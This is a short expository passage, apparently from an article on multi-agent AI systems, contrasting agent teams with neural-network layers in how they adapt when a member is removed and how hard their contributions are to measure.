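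The comparison with layers has limits, because agents can respond in ways that layers can't. A layer performs one calculation and passes the result forward, but an agent can use a tool, ask another agent for help or send work back to an earlier one. When a layer is removed, later layers receive only different numbers, whereas an agent can read that another agent is missing and make a new plan, as some did in El Kandoussi's group chats.

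A model's layers learn together during training, which could explain why some of them counteract others. Developers often build teams from models that were never trained together, so there is no particular reason to expect agents to counteract each other as often. Measurements are also harder to interpret in a team. Inside a network, the layers' contributions add up to a token's score, apart from the effect of normalisation, and an experimenter can repeat the calculation almost exactly, whereas the quality of a report is not a sum of the agents' contributions, and a small change in one message can change what the whole team does.
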